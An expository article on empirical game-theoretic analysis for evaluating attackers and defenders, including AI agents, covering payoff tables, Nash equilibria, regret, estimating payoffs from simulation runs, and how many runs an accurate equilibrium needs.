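# Empirical game-theoretic analysis for evaluating AI attackers and defenders

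## Why attackers and defenders are evaluated as a game

Empirical game-theoretic analysis (EGTA) applies game theory to contests that are too complicated to describe in equations but can be simulated. Classical game theory starts from a table or tree that lists each player's options and what every combination of choices is worth to each player. Nobody can write one out by hand for an intrusion into a company network, or for a language model that reads email in which a stranger may have planted instructions. An analyst using EGTA instead runs the contestants against each other in a simulator, records the result of each pairing, and treats the record as the game. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, trace the earliest published example to William Walsh's 2001 doctoral thesis, which studied bidding in supply chains. Researchers have since applied the method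 to auctions, poker and computer security.

Empirical game-theoretic analysis suits security because both sides adapt. In network defence, the attacker probes for weaknesses and changes tactics when one fails, while the defender spreads a limited monitoring effort over a network it sees only in part (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026, *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*). Evaluations usually fix one side's strategy. CAGE Challenge 4, a benchmark for defenders that learn to protect a simulated network, ranks them by average score against a single scripted attacker. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) found in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* that the benchmark's two reference defenders lose about six times as much against a more damaging attacker. Most security tests of language-model agents also use a fixed attack strategy, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security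 Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). In one case, attacks written for the particular model raised the success rate from 11% to 81% (US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*).

Testing against a fixed opponent is a problem because the evaluator chooses the attack before picking the best defender, while a real attacker can learn or guess what the defender is and then choose an attack. Picking the defender with the highest score makes this worse, since that score may depend on quirks of the one attack used in the test.

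### Two defenders and two attackers

A small invented example illustrates most of the theory the method needs. A company can run defence program D1 or D2, and an attacker can run attack program A1 or A2. Each number is the probability that the attacker breaches the network in one contest.

| | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| **D1** | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| **D2** | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Each program is a strategy, meaning a complete rule for how to act throughout the contest. A strategy can be a trained neural network that issues commands, or a language model together with its prompt, tools and budget. Changing the prompt creates a new strategy, which needs a new row in the table. A profile consists of one strategy for each player, such as D1 against A2, and a player's payoff is the average value of the profile to that player. Here the attacker's payoff is the probability of a breach and the defender's is the negative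 of that probability. The game is therefore zero-sum, because any gain for one side is an equal loss for the other.

Using average payoffs assumes that the players rank gambles by their expected payoff, as *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* (Osborne, 2004) explains. A company that considers one ruinous breach far worse than ten minor ones can still use the method, but its payoffs have to reflect that preference, which a simple count of breaches doesn't do.

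Suppose the evaluator's benchmark contains only A1. D1 lets A1 through 10% of the time and D2 lets it through 60% of the time, so the company installs D1. An attacker who switches to A2 then gets in 70% of the time, which is more often than either A1 or A2 gets past D2. If the evaluator adds A2 to the benchmark and averages the two columns, both defenders score 0.4, so the averages don't show that D1 has the worse worst case.

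A2 is the attacker's best response to D1, meaning the strategy that works best for the attacker against it. The company can respond with D2, which cuts A2 to 20%. The attacker then returns to A1 and gets 60%, the company returns to D1, and the cycle repeats. For every pair of programs in this table, one side can do better by switching.

A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile from which neither player gains by switching alone. John Nash defined it in 1950 and proved that every finite game has one. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the default solution concept of game theory. The proof depends on mixed strategies, in which a player picks among its programs at random with fixed probabilities. The programs with positive probability form the mixture's support.

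### Solving the table

Let the company run D1 with probability *p* and D2 the rest of the time. The breach rate then depends on the attacker:

- against A1 it is 0.1*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*) = 0.6 − 0.5*p*
- against A2 it is 0.7*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.5*p*

The first line falls as *p* increases, and the second rises. The attacking side will choose whichever attacker has the higher breach rate, so the company does best where the lines cross. Setting 0.6 − 0.5*p* equal to 0.2 + 0.5*p* gives *p* = 0.4, where the breach rate is 0.4 against either attacker. At any other *p*, one of the two attackers has a breach rate above 0.4.

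The attacker's probabilities are found the same way. If the attacker uses A1 with probability *q*, the breach rate is 0.7 − 0.6*q* against D1 and 0.2 + 0.4*q* against D2. Both rates equal 0.4 at *q* = 0.5. In equilibrium, the company runs D1 with probability 0.4, the attacker runs A1 with probability 0.5, and 40% of contests end in a breach. The company's best single program, D2, has a worst-case breach rate of 0.6, so randomising lowers the worst case by 20 percentage points.

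Osborne interprets a mixture like this in two ways. A single player can randomise afresh in every contest, or 40% of a population of companies can always run D1 while the other 60% always run D2. An attacker who meets a random member of that population faces the same odds as one who meets the randomising player. The second interpretation may be more natural for a firm with many sites.

### What the equilibrium promises

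No attacker in the table, or mixture of them, can exceed 0.4 against the company's mixture, even if the company publishes its probabilities. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) explains that in finite two-player zero-sum games, a defender who publicly commits to a mixture reaches the same solution as one who moves at the same time as the attacker. This mattered in practice because Los Angeles airport and the US air marshals were already using software that randomises patrols on the assumption that attackers watch before they strike. The attacker may know the probabilities but must not know which program was drawn to run today.

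The equilibrium limits the breach rate to 40% only against the attackers in the table. A third attacker, A3, could first probe the network to identify the defender, then attack as A2 would against D1 and as A1 would against D2. If the probing never errs and carries no penalty, A3 breaches D1 70% of the time and D2 60% of the time. Against the company's mixture, it succeeds in 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 64% of contests. Once A3 is added to the table, the company does best by always running D2, the defender that the A1 benchmark ranked last, and accepting a breach rate of 60%.

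Regret measures how far a profile is from equilibrium. A player's regret is what it could gain by switching to a best response, and exploitability is the larger of the two players' regrets. Suppose the company runs D1 half the time and the attacker runs A1 60% of the time, for a breach rate of 0.39. The attacker could raise the rate to 0.45 by always running A2, so its regret is 0.06. The company could lower the rate to 0.34 by always running D1, so its regret is 0.05. Exploitability is therefore 0.06, and the profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 0.06, because neither player can gain more than that by switching.

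Not all papers aggregate regret this way. *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) adds the regrets, which would give 0.11 here. The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) calls the maximum more standard in game theory because it matches the definition of an ε-Nash equilibrium. Either figure depends on which alternatives the calculation includes. For example, the profile in which the company plays its 40–60 mixture and the attacker plays its 50–50 mixture has zero regret in the two-by-two table, but the attacker's regret is 0.24 when A3 is available.

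Many real contests are general-sum, which means the two sides may value outcomes differently. Korzhyk and colleagues say that deployed security games are general-sum because an attacker may care about the cost of mounting the attack, or about its propaganda value, when neither matters much to the defender. In equilibrium, it is still true that nobody gains by switching strategy alone, but this now limits only what the attacker can gain by its own measure. Two attacks can be equally attractive to the attacker and harm the defender by very different amounts. Committing to a strategy first is also no longer equivalent to moving simultaneously. In a small game from Korzhyk and colleagues, a player who openly commits to a fifty-fifty mixture gets a payoff of 2.5, while the only equilibrium of the simultaneous version gives that player a payoff of 1.

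An equilibrium also does not predict how the two sides will play. If each side keeps switching to its best response in the breach table, they will cycle forever. More generally, Milionis and colleagues proved that no rule for adjusting play can meet a minimal set of conditions and lead to an equilibrium in every game. The figure of 0.4 is what the company can secure by playing the mixture, though real attackers may well act differently and do worse.

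### The true game, the restricted game and the empirical game

The table so far has a short list of strategies and exact numbers. An evaluator has neither, and three terms describe what is lost without them.

The true game is the one the simulator defines, with exact payoffs and every allowed strategy. In a network simulator, those strategies include every way of choosing actions in response to every possible sequence of alerts, which is far too many to list. The restricted game keeps the exact payoffs but limits each player to the strategies the evaluator has collected so far. The two-by-two breach table is a restricted game, and A3 is in the true game but not in the table. The empirical game has the same rows and columns as the restricted game, but the evaluator estimates its payoffs from a finite number of simulation runs.

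Estimation error alone can make the solution wrong. Suppose D1's true breach rate against A2 is 0.7, but the evaluator runs the pair ten times and counts five breaches. Ten runs would produce five or fewer about 15% of the time. With 0.5 in that cell and the other three cells exactly right, the solution shifts to running D1 half the time, with an estimated breach rate of 35%. A2 would actually breach that mixture 45% of the time. More runs of these four pairs would correct the estimate, but they would not reveal A3.

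Missing strategies can distort an evaluation more than this small example suggests. *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2021) contains a hand-built zero-sum game in which the empirical game's equilibrium has more regret in the true game than any other pair of single strategies in the table.

Wellman and colleagues list two further departures. The table treats each strategy as a single choice made at the outset, although a player following it may react to new observations over hundreds of steps. The simulator is also a model, so even a perfect solution of the game it defines applies to a simulated contest that may differ from the one on a live network.

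### The order of work

An evaluator first builds the table from available defenders and attackers, such as existing products, scripted attacks and trained policies. Estimating the payoffs takes most of the computing time, because each pair needs many runs of the simulator, and twenty defenders and twenty attackers make 400 pairs. Solving the estimated table takes milliseconds, according to Lanier and colleagues. The evaluator then searches, usually with reinforcement learning, for a new attacker that beats the defender's current mixture and a new defender that beats the attacker's. Each becomes a new column or row, with new cells to estimate, and the cycle repeats. It stops when the search finds no improvement for either side, though a weak search can also find nothing when an A3 exists.

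## Building a game from simulation runs

The breach table's numbers were given, but an evaluator has to produce them, using a method from research on automated trading. After his thesis on supply-chain bidding, Walsh joined a group at IBM. According to the survey by Wellman and colleagues, that group published the first paper to advocate equilibrium analysis of games estimated by simulation, in 2002. The paper covered pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents and three strategies. Researchers at the University of Michigan developed the approach over the next two decades, and it got its name around the time of Wellman (2006), *Methods for Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*. Much of their material came from the Trading Agent Competition, a yearly tournament in which research groups enter independently written trading programs.

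### Players and strategies

The evaluator first decides who the players are. A player is anyone who chooses a strategy independently, so five attacking programs under one operator count as one player, while five companies that each set their own security policy count as five. Everyone else, such as simulated employees who open malicious attachments, is part of the simulator and behaves in a fixed way. Wellman, Kim and Duong (2013), in *Analyzing Incentives for Protocol Compliance in Complex Domains*, studied a network protocol in which machines connect only through introductions from machines they already know. They sorted the machines into four roles and gave all players in a role the same options and payoffs.

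The evaluator next chooses the strategies. Some are hand-written rules that encode current practice. Others come from a template with adjustable settings. In the routing study, the settings included how good a machine's reputation had to be before others accepted an introduction to it, and the researchers classed each combination as compliant with the protocol or not. A trained neural network is also such a template, with a great many settings chosen by a learning algorithm. It can find behaviour that nobody thought to write down, but the evaluator has to train it and may struggle to explain why the policy wins.

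A narrow template isolates one decision, but the result can depend heavily on which strategies the evaluator includes. In *Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament*, Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues studied a game in which six computer makers buy parts and sell PCs over a simulated year. They compared two versions of their own program that differed only in whether the program ordered huge quantities of parts on the first day. With only these two strategies, the only pure equilibrium had four makers ordering aggressively, and in the symmetric mixed equilibrium each maker lost $9.59 million on average. They then added a maker that blocked the others' early orders by placing an enormous order itself. The other makers then made average profits of $5.92 million or $7.01 million in the two symmetric equilibria. When all six could choose to block, every pure equilibrium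 included between one and three blockers.

The evaluator also has to decide how much memory to allow a strategy. Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2007), in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game*, tested archived tournament programs that could adapt within a game but not from one game to the next. Several of the original entrants could do both, including the top scorer of 2005 and 2006. A security evaluator faces the same problem with an attacker who learns from weeks of failed attempts. Unless a single run covers those weeks, the table will contain a weaker attacker than the real one.

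### When the player is a language model

When a language model plays a game, its payoff also depends on the software around it. In *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games* (2026), five agents played bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games. When an agent used a language model, the model only proposed moves, which had to pass the same validator as moves from fixed rules. A different validator could produce different results with the same model, so the validator is part of the strategy.

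An LLM agent's strategy includes details that look incidental, such as the prompt language. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) keeps a separate cell for each combination of model, prompt language and payoff scale, for a total of 250 cells with 40 ten-round games in each. The payoff scale is part of the game, while the model and the language are part of the strategy. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) also reports payoffs separately by model, language and assigned personality. An evaluator who pools results across languages is testing an attacker that picks its language at random, whereas a real attacker would use whichever language works best.

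A token budget, which limits how much text the model can process, can be a rule of the game or part of a strategy. If the contest imposes the same budget on every attacker, it is a rule of the simulator. If attackers can buy more tokens, each budget is a separate strategy, and its cost has to be subtracted from the attacker's payoff. Otherwise, large budgets will have an advantage in the payoff table simply because they are free.

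### Turning outcomes into payoffs

At the end of a run, the simulator's log might show a breach, six hours of downtime, forty false alarms and $200 of spending by the attacker. The game needs one number for each player, and the usual way to get it is a weighted sum:

- defender's cost = *L* × breaches + *c* × hours offline + *f* × false alarms
- attacker's payoff = *G* × breaches − *k* × effort

The weights are judgements about what each outcome is worth. Many simulators have a built-in score with weights already chosen, and those choices are not always sensible. An evaluator can also make the game zero-sum by setting the attacker's payoff equal to the defender's loss. That makes the game easier to solve, but it assumes that the attacker values every false alarm as much as the defender dislikes it.

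The choice of weights can reverse a best response. Take the breach table from the previous section and suppose a breach costs the company $100,000. D1 works by disconnecting machines at the slightest suspicion, which takes them offline for eight hours per contest, while D2 causes one hour of downtime. Neither figure depends on the attacker. If an hour offline costs $10,000, the company's average costs in thousands of dollars are:

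| | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| **D1** | 90 | 150 |
| **D2** | 70 | 30 |

When only breaches counted, D1 was the best response to A1. Now D2 is cheaper against both attackers, so the company always runs it. An attacker who cares only about breaches responds with A1 and succeeds 60% of the time, up from 40% in the original equilibrium. The company still saves money, because D2 costs it $70,000 per contest, while the old mixture of 40% D1 and 60% D2 would cost $78,000.

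With a smaller downtime charge of $3,000 an hour, D1 is again the best response to A1 and D2 to A2, so the equilibrium is mixed. The company still runs D1 40% of the time, because the attacker's breach rates haven't changed and that proportion still makes A1 and A2 equally attractive to the attacker. But the attacker now plays A1 71% of the time instead of 50%, so anyone looking only at the defender's mixture would miss the effect of downtime.

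The game is now general-sum because the attacker gains nothing from downtime, but zero-sum methods still find its equilibria. The evaluator can make the game zero-sum by adding the defender's loss from downtime to the attacker's payoff. Against D1, this raises the payoffs of A1 and A2 by the same amount, and likewise against D2, so the attacker's preference between A1 and A2 doesn't change. The same adjustment works for any loss that depends only on the strategy of the player who bears it, such as a licence fee or the attacker's computing bill. It generally fails if one attack causes more disconnections than another.

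An evaluator who keeps the full logs can change the weights later and recompute the table without new runs. But a defender trained under the old weights may be a poor choice under the new ones.

Some scores don't work as payoffs. The platform used in *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games* converts each result into a percentile adjusted for the opponent. That is useful for a leaderboard, but a game table needs the unadjusted result because the table records how payoffs depend on the opponent. Percentiles also discard the size of wins and losses, which matters when the players randomise.

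### Running the profiles

The evaluator then runs each profile many times and enters each player's average payoff in the table. These runs can require a lot of computation. Jordan and colleagues ran more than 12,000 games in their supply-chain study, each of which occupied seven processors for an hour.

Some runs fail for technical reasons. Jordan and colleagues discarded any game in which the server received nothing from one of the programs on six or more of the 220 simulated days. The same filter removed 25 of the 96 games in the 2005 tournament. In a security simulator, a rule like this could wrongly discard some of the attacker's successes, because a defender may have stopped responding after the attacker crashed it.

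Part of the noise in the remaining runs comes from luck that the evaluator can measure. Profits in the supply-chain game depend heavily on how many PCs customers request, which varies at random. A strategy that happens to meet strong demand in its thirty runs will look better than it is. The method of control variates corrects for this by estimating how profit varies with demand and then subtracting the effect of unusual demand. Jordan and colleagues calculated

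adjusted profit = profit − Σ δₛ(Qₛ − Q̄ₛ).

The sum runs over three segments of the PC market. Qₛ is the number of PCs that customers requested in segment *s* during the game, Q̄ₛ is its average, and δₛ is the estimated extra profit per additional request. For cheap PCs in 2005, δₛ was about $70. If customers requested 10,000 more of them than average, the researchers subtracted about $700,000 from each maker's profit.

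The number of runs saved depends on how much of the noise the measured variable explains. If demand explains 40% of the variance in a strategy's profit, adjusting for demand removes that variance, and the evaluator needs about 40% fewer runs for the same precision. In the two tournaments that Jordan and colleagues analysed, demand explained 35% and 46% of the variance in average profit. *Strategic Interactions in a Supply Chain Game* (Wellman, Estelle and colleagues, 2005), an earlier study of the 2003 game, used the same kind of adjustment and reduced the simulation needed by up to 50%, according to the survey.

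To make the adjustment, an evaluator has to know the average of the luck variable, which often takes little computation to find. Estelle and colleagues simulated customer demand alone 200,000 times; running the full game that many times would have taken 22.8 years. Their correction changed the average result in tournament games without the blocking strategy from a loss of $4.02 million to a loss of $1.41 million. In games with the strategy, the average profit rose from $3.97 million to $5.20 million, so the strategy still looked beneficial, but by a smaller margin.

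In network defence, a suitable variable might be the number of unpatched machines in the random network that the simulator generates. The number of infected machines at the end of the run would be a bad choice because the defender influences it, so adjusting for it would remove part of the effect the evaluator wants to measure.

### How the table grows

With *n* players and |S| strategies each, there are |S|ⁿ profiles. Three players with three strategies each give 27 profiles, and six players with six strategies each give 46,656. There are fewer distinct profiles if the players are interchangeable, meaning that they have the same strategies and payoffs depend only on how many players use each one. The count is then the binomial coefficient C(*n* + |S| − 1, *n*), which is 10 for the smaller game and 462 for the larger.

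The heuristic payoff table, which Walsh and his IBM colleagues introduced in 2002, takes advantage of this by giving each combination of counts one row. Wellman and colleagues illustrate it with three bidders in a series of auctions. Each bidder offers a fixed fraction of what the next item is worth to it, either 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. They simulated each distinct profile 10,000 times. These are the four rows in which nobody bids 0.7:

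| Bidders at 0.3 | Bidders at 0.5 | Payoff to each at 0.3 | Payoff to each at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 51.5 | – |
| 2 | 1 | 44.7 | 44.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 36.9 | 40.9 |
| 0 | 3 | – | 36.8 |

A bidder who switches from 0.5 to 0.3 moves the game up one row. In the second row, the lone bidder at 0.5 would raise its payoff from 44.2 to 51.5 by switching. The same switch raises the bidder's payoff in every row, though by only 0.1 in the bottom row. The full table, which includes 0.7, has one equilibrium, in which all three bid 0.3.

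Symmetry doesn't reduce the number of profiles in a two-player security game, because the attacker and defender aren't interchangeable. In larger games, it can reduce the number considerably. If three identical defenders face two identical attackers and everyone has four policies, symmetry within each side reduces the 1,024 profiles to 200.

When even the reduced number of profiles is too large, an evaluator can approximate the game with fewer players. Jordan and colleagues applied each choice of strategy to two of the six computer makers, which cut the number of profiles from 462 to 56. But because the two makers then switch together, the table doesn't show what one could gain by switching alone, which is needed to identify an equilibrium. In *Scaling Simulation-Based Game Analysis through Deviation-Preserving Reduction*, Wiedenbeck and Wellman proposed a version that keeps this information.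 Each player in the small game controls a single player in the full one and treats the other players as blocks that act together. According to the survey, such approximations can be arbitrarily bad in the worst case, but this one has been reasonably accurate in a range of natural games.

### Whole policies or individual moves

All of these tables are in normal form, with each whole strategy as a single row or column. This is convenient for evaluating AI systems because the evaluator doesn't need to see inside them, so the same table can include a vendor's closed product and a ten-line script.

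The table does not record why a policy won. A defender that responds well when an alarm sounds and badly when it doesn't gets a single average score across both cases. A policy that combines the good parts of two others needs its own row and its own simulation runs. The alternative is the extensive form, a tree that branches at each decision and chance event and marks which situations a player can't tell apart.

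A full tree of a realistic simulator would be far too large, so *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2022) keeps only a few important branches. In the paper's simplest game, player 1 chooses an action, a chance event comes out as A or B, and player 2 sees the event but not the action. Player 1 could be an attacker choosing a method, and the event could be whether an alarm sounds.

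In their example, player 1's average payoff over ten runs of one profile is 95.9, which is the figure a normal-form table would record. Event A occurred in six of those runs, with an average payoff of 97.5, and event B in the other four, with an average of 93.5. In ten runs of another profile in which player 1 takes the same action, A occurred five times. Player 2 moves after the event, so all twenty runs can be used to estimate the probability of A, which gives 11/20, or 0.55. The tree's estimate of the payoff is therefore 0.55 × 97.5 + 0.45 × 93.5 = 95.7.

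Both methods are unbiased, but the tree extracts more information from each run. Konicki and colleagues proved, under some assumptions about the noise, that if *c* profiles share a branch, the bound on the payoff error shrinks by a factor of √*c*, so four such profiles halve it. In experiments on three invented games, the tree's payoff estimates had lower average error than the normal form's in all three. In the largest game, adding strategies without adding runs increased the normal-form error but not the tree's.

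The tree can take longer to compute. In the second game, an automated search for new strategies always finished within six minutes using the normal form, but took between three minutes and five hours using the tree. The tree version also needs a simulator that reports the relevant events and an analyst who knows where they belong in the tree. These requirements are easy enough to meet when the event is an alarm, but harder when a player is a language model whose next action may depend on anything in a long transcript.

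Adding a trained policy is also harder in a tree than in a table, where it becomes one more row. *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (2025) points out that in a tree the analyst has to decide which parts of the policy to include and where to attach them. Most published work still uses the table, or normal form.

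## How many simulation runs an estimated equilibrium needs

The payoffs in an empirical game are averages over a finite number of simulation runs, so they are almost never exactly right, and the equilibrium is calculated from slightly wrong numbers. Larger payoff errors can make the equilibrium more wrong, and the evaluator can limit those errors by running more simulations.

### From payoff errors to regret

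Let τ be the largest error in either player's estimated payoffs. In *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018) proved that any Nash equilibrium of the estimated table is a 2τ-Nash equilibrium of the restricted game with exact payoffs. For example, if every payoff is within 0.05 of its true value, neither player can gain more than 0.10 by switching to another strategy in the table.

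The proof takes one line. Write û for an estimated payoff to the first player and u for the exact one. The payoff of a mixture is a weighted average of table entries, so its error is also at most τ. Let (*x*, *y*) be an equilibrium of the estimated table, and suppose the first player switches from *x* to some other strategy *s*. Then

u(*s*, *y*) ≤ û(*s*, *y*) + τ ≤ û(*x*, *y*) + τ ≤ u(*x*, *y*) + 2τ.

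The first and last steps use the limit on payoff errors. The middle step holds because *x* is a best response to *y* in the estimated table. The same argument works for the second player, and the game doesn't have to be zero-sum.

Regret can be far below this limit, as it is in the breach table example from the first section. An unlucky evaluator estimated D1's breach rate against A2 as 0.5 when it was really 0.7, so τ is 0.2 and the theorem limits regret to 0.4. In the estimated equilibrium, the company runs D1 half the time and the attacker uses A1 37.5% of the time. If they played this way, 41.25% of contests would end in a breach. The attacker could raise that to 45% by always using A2, and the company could lower it to 35% by always running D2. The company's gain is the larger of the two, so the exploitability is 0.0625, less than a sixth of the limit.

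Regret reaches 2τ only when two estimates are off by τ in opposite directions. Suppose one attacker gets past two defenders 40% and 30% of the time. If the evaluator underestimates the first rate by five points and overestimates the second by five, both come out at 35%. Always running the worse defender is then an equilibrium of the estimated table, but its true regret is ten points. An error does less harm in a cell that has little weight in the equilibrium, and Lanier and colleagues have proved a tighter bound that accounts for this.

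### Spurious equilibria

A spurious equilibrium is an equilibrium of the estimated table but not of the exact game. By this definition, almost every estimated mixed equilibrium is spurious, because a small payoff error shifts its probabilities. Small errors can also remove a true equilibrium from the table.

Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games*, dealt with both problems at once. Their starting point is a uniform approximation, meaning an estimated game in which every payoff is within the same distance τ of the truth. Let E(Γ) be the set of equilibria of the exact game Γ, let Γ̂ be the estimated game, and let a subscript give the amount of regret allowed. They proved that

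E(Γ) ⊆ E₂τ(Γ̂) ⊆ E₄τ(Γ).

Every equilibrium of the exact game is a 2τ-equilibrium of the estimated game, and every 2τ-equilibrium of the estimated game is a 4τ-equilibrium of the exact game. This is because payoff errors of at most τ change the regret of any profile by at most 2τ. An equilibrium of the exact game has no regret there, so it has at most 2τ in the estimated game. A profile with regret of at most 2τ in the estimated game has at most 4τ in the exact game.

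An evaluator who wants to be sure of finding every true equilibrium therefore has to accept some poor candidates. In the breach example, the true equilibrium has a regret of 0.06 in the estimated table, so a search for exact equilibria would miss it. A search that allows a regret of up to 0.4 would find it, but would also accept D1 against A1. The true regret of that profile is 0.6, because the attacker can raise its success rate from 10% to 70% by switching strategies. This is within the 4τ limit of 0.8.

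Running more simulations reduces the number of profiles mistaken for equilibria. Wellman and colleagues generated 100 random auction games, each with three bidders who had three strategies each, and checked which of the 27 pure profiles looked like approximate equilibria. With 100 samples per profile, many spurious equilibria appeared, but they steadily disappeared as the number of samples rose to 1,000.

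An estimated equilibrium can have low regret without resembling a true one or having similar consequences. Suppose a company has one defence and an attacker has two possible attacks. The first is worth 0.50 to the attacker and causes the company a loss of 0.1, while the second is worth 0.49 and causes a loss of 0.9. In the true equilibrium, the attacker uses the first. If the evaluator overestimates the second attack's value by 0.02, the attacker uses the second in the estimated equilibrium, and the company's predicted loss rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The 2τ theorem still holds, because the attacker gives up only 0.01 by using the second attack.

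Checking all the 2τ-equilibria would reveal both attacks here, but it would not show which loss to expect. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) points out that the worst 2τ-equilibrium of the estimated game can be arbitrarily worse than the worst equilibrium of the exact game.

A defender's worst case is easier to estimate. Cousins, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games*, showed that estimates of a strategy's payoff against the most damaging opponent in the table, and of the best worst-case payoff any mixture can secure, are off by at most τ. In the example, the company's worst case is a loss of 0.9 whichever attack the evaluator expects. In a general-sum game, the worst case is therefore a safer number to report than the loss at an estimated equilibrium.

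### Runs per pair

To use any of these results, the evaluator has to keep τ small without knowing the exact payoffs. Tuyls and colleagues did this with Hoeffding's 1963 inequality. If *m* independent results all lie in a range of width *c*, the probability that their average differs from the true mean by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2*m*ε²/*c*²).

That covers one payoff, and the evaluator needs all of them to be accurate at the same time. The probability that at least one misses is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities. With |Γ| payoffs and a total allowance of δ, it is enough to give each payoff an allowance of δ/|Γ|. Solving for *m* gives the number of runs per pair:

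*m* ≥ *c*² ln(2|Γ|/δ) / (2ε²)

- *m* is the number of runs of each attacker-defender pair.
- *c* is the width of the payoff range, which is 1 for payoffs between 0 and 1.
- |Γ| is the number of payoffs to estimate. A zero-sum game has one per pair and a general-sum game has two.
- δ is the accepted probability that any payoff misses by more than ε.
- ε is the largest payoff error the evaluator will accept, so the 2τ theorem applies with τ = ε.

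A zero-sum game with 21 defenders and 21 attackers has 441 payoffs to estimate. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and ε and δ are both 0.05, then ln(2 × 441/0.05) is about 9.78. Dividing that by 2 × 0.05² gives 1,956 runs per defender-attacker pair, or about 863,000 in all.

If the evaluator repeated the whole exercise many times, at least 95% of the resulting tables would have every payoff within 0.05 of its true value. At any equilibrium of such a table, no player could gain more than 0.10 in the restricted game by switching to another strategy in that game. This guarantee holds however many equilibria the evaluator computes and whatever method it uses, but it covers only these 42 strategies.

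The total number of runs depends mostly on the number of pairs and the accuracy required. A single payoff would need 738 runs, and making all 441 accurate at once multiplies the runs per pair by less than three. Lowering δ to 0.01 adds only 16%. A general-sum version has twice as many payoffs but needs just 7% more runs, because each run produces a payoff for both players. Halving ε quadruples the total to about 3.4 million runs, and doubling the number of strategies on each side multiplies the original total by about 4.6.

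Whether 863,000 runs are practical depends on the simulator. The supply-chain game in the previous section took seven processor-hours per run, so a table of this size would take about six million processor-hours. A simple network simulator might finish all the runs in an afternoon.

A simulated contest might start from a random condition, such as a randomly chosen recording of real network traffic, and these conditions can take a lot of work to collect. Cousins and colleagues count conditions separately from simulator runs because the evaluator can reuse each condition for every pair. In the example, 1,956 recordings would be enough for all 441 pairs. Reuse makes the errors in different cells depend on one another, but adding up the probabilities of a miss is still valid. Tuyls and colleagues instead multiplied the probabilities of success, which gives a slightly smaller sample but assumes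 the errors are independent.

Published tables often fall far short of these numbers. Tuyls and colleagues examined a table of three versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in which the three pairs had played 63, 65 and 133 games. They could guarantee with a probability of only 0.78 that the estimated win rates were within 0.15 of the true ones. That puts the estimated equilibrium within 0.30 of a true one, on a scale where always winning is worth 1.

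Their other example, a three-by-three table for Leduc poker (a simplified game with a six-card deck), used 100 samples per cell. An error ε of 0.05 with 95% confidence would have required 886,000 per cell. That figure is so high partly because the payoffs run from −13 to 13, so an error of 0.05 is only 0.2% of the range. An error of 5% of the range would require about 1,300 samples per cell. An evaluator who measures payoffs in dollars should therefore choose ε based on what difference in dollars would change a decision.

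### Using less noisy payoffs to save runs

Hoeffding's inequality uses the range of the results but not how much they vary within it. Its bound therefore has to hold even in the noisiest possible case, where half the results are at each end of the range. Results for many pairs in a security table vary much less than that, because one side nearly always wins.

George Bennett's inequality of 1962 takes the variance into account. In the form that Cousins and colleagues use, it is enough to have

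*m* ≥ 2 ln(2|Γ|/δ) × (*c*/(3ε) + *v*/ε²),

where *v* is the largest variance of any payoff in the table. If each run ends in either a breach or no breach, and the breach rate is *r*, the variance is *r*(1 − *r*). That is 0.25 at a breach rate of 50% but only 0.0475 at 5% or 95%. Suppose every pair in the 21-by-21 table has a breach rate of at most 5% or at least 95%. Bennett's inequality then requires 502 runs per pair, about a quarter of Hoeffding's number. At a breach rate of 50%, it requires 2,086, slightly more than Hoeffding's.

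The control variates in the previous section also reduce the number of runs that Bennett's inequality requires, as long as the adjustment doesn't widen the range much. They don't reduce the number that Hoeffding's inequality requires.

The evaluator rarely knows the variances in advance and has to estimate them from the same runs, with a margin in case the estimates are too low. In the same example, Cousins and colleagues' upper bound with estimated variances is about 1,400 runs per pair, so having to estimate the variances removes most of the reduction in runs. The margin matters less when the evaluator wants high accuracy. For ε = 0.01, Hoeffding's inequality requires 48,890 runs per pair, while the version with estimated variances requires at most about 14,800.

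If every pair gets the same number of runs, a single evenly matched pair removes the saving, because *v* is the largest variance in the table. It makes more sense to give each pair only as many runs as its own variance requires. Suppose 400 of the 441 pairs have breach rates of at most 5% or at least 95%, and the other 41 are close contests. If the variances were known, the evaluator could run each pair in the first group 502 times and each pair in the second 1,956 times, for a total of about 281,000 runs, a third of the original number.

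### Stopping early

With progressive sampling with pruning, the evaluator can find such an allocation without knowing the variances in advance. The evaluator first runs every pair a modest number of times and calculates a margin of error for each payoff from its observed variance. The evaluator then stops running pairs whose margins are below ε, increases the sample for the rest by a fixed percentage, such as 10%, and checks again until no pairs remain.

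Repeated checks give a noisy payoff more chances to look settled by luck, so the algorithm divides the failure allowance δ among the rounds. Cousins and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every payoff in the finished table is within ε of its true value. They also showed that the number of runs is close to the minimum for any method with the same guarantee, apart from logarithmic factors and a term that matters less as ε shrinks.

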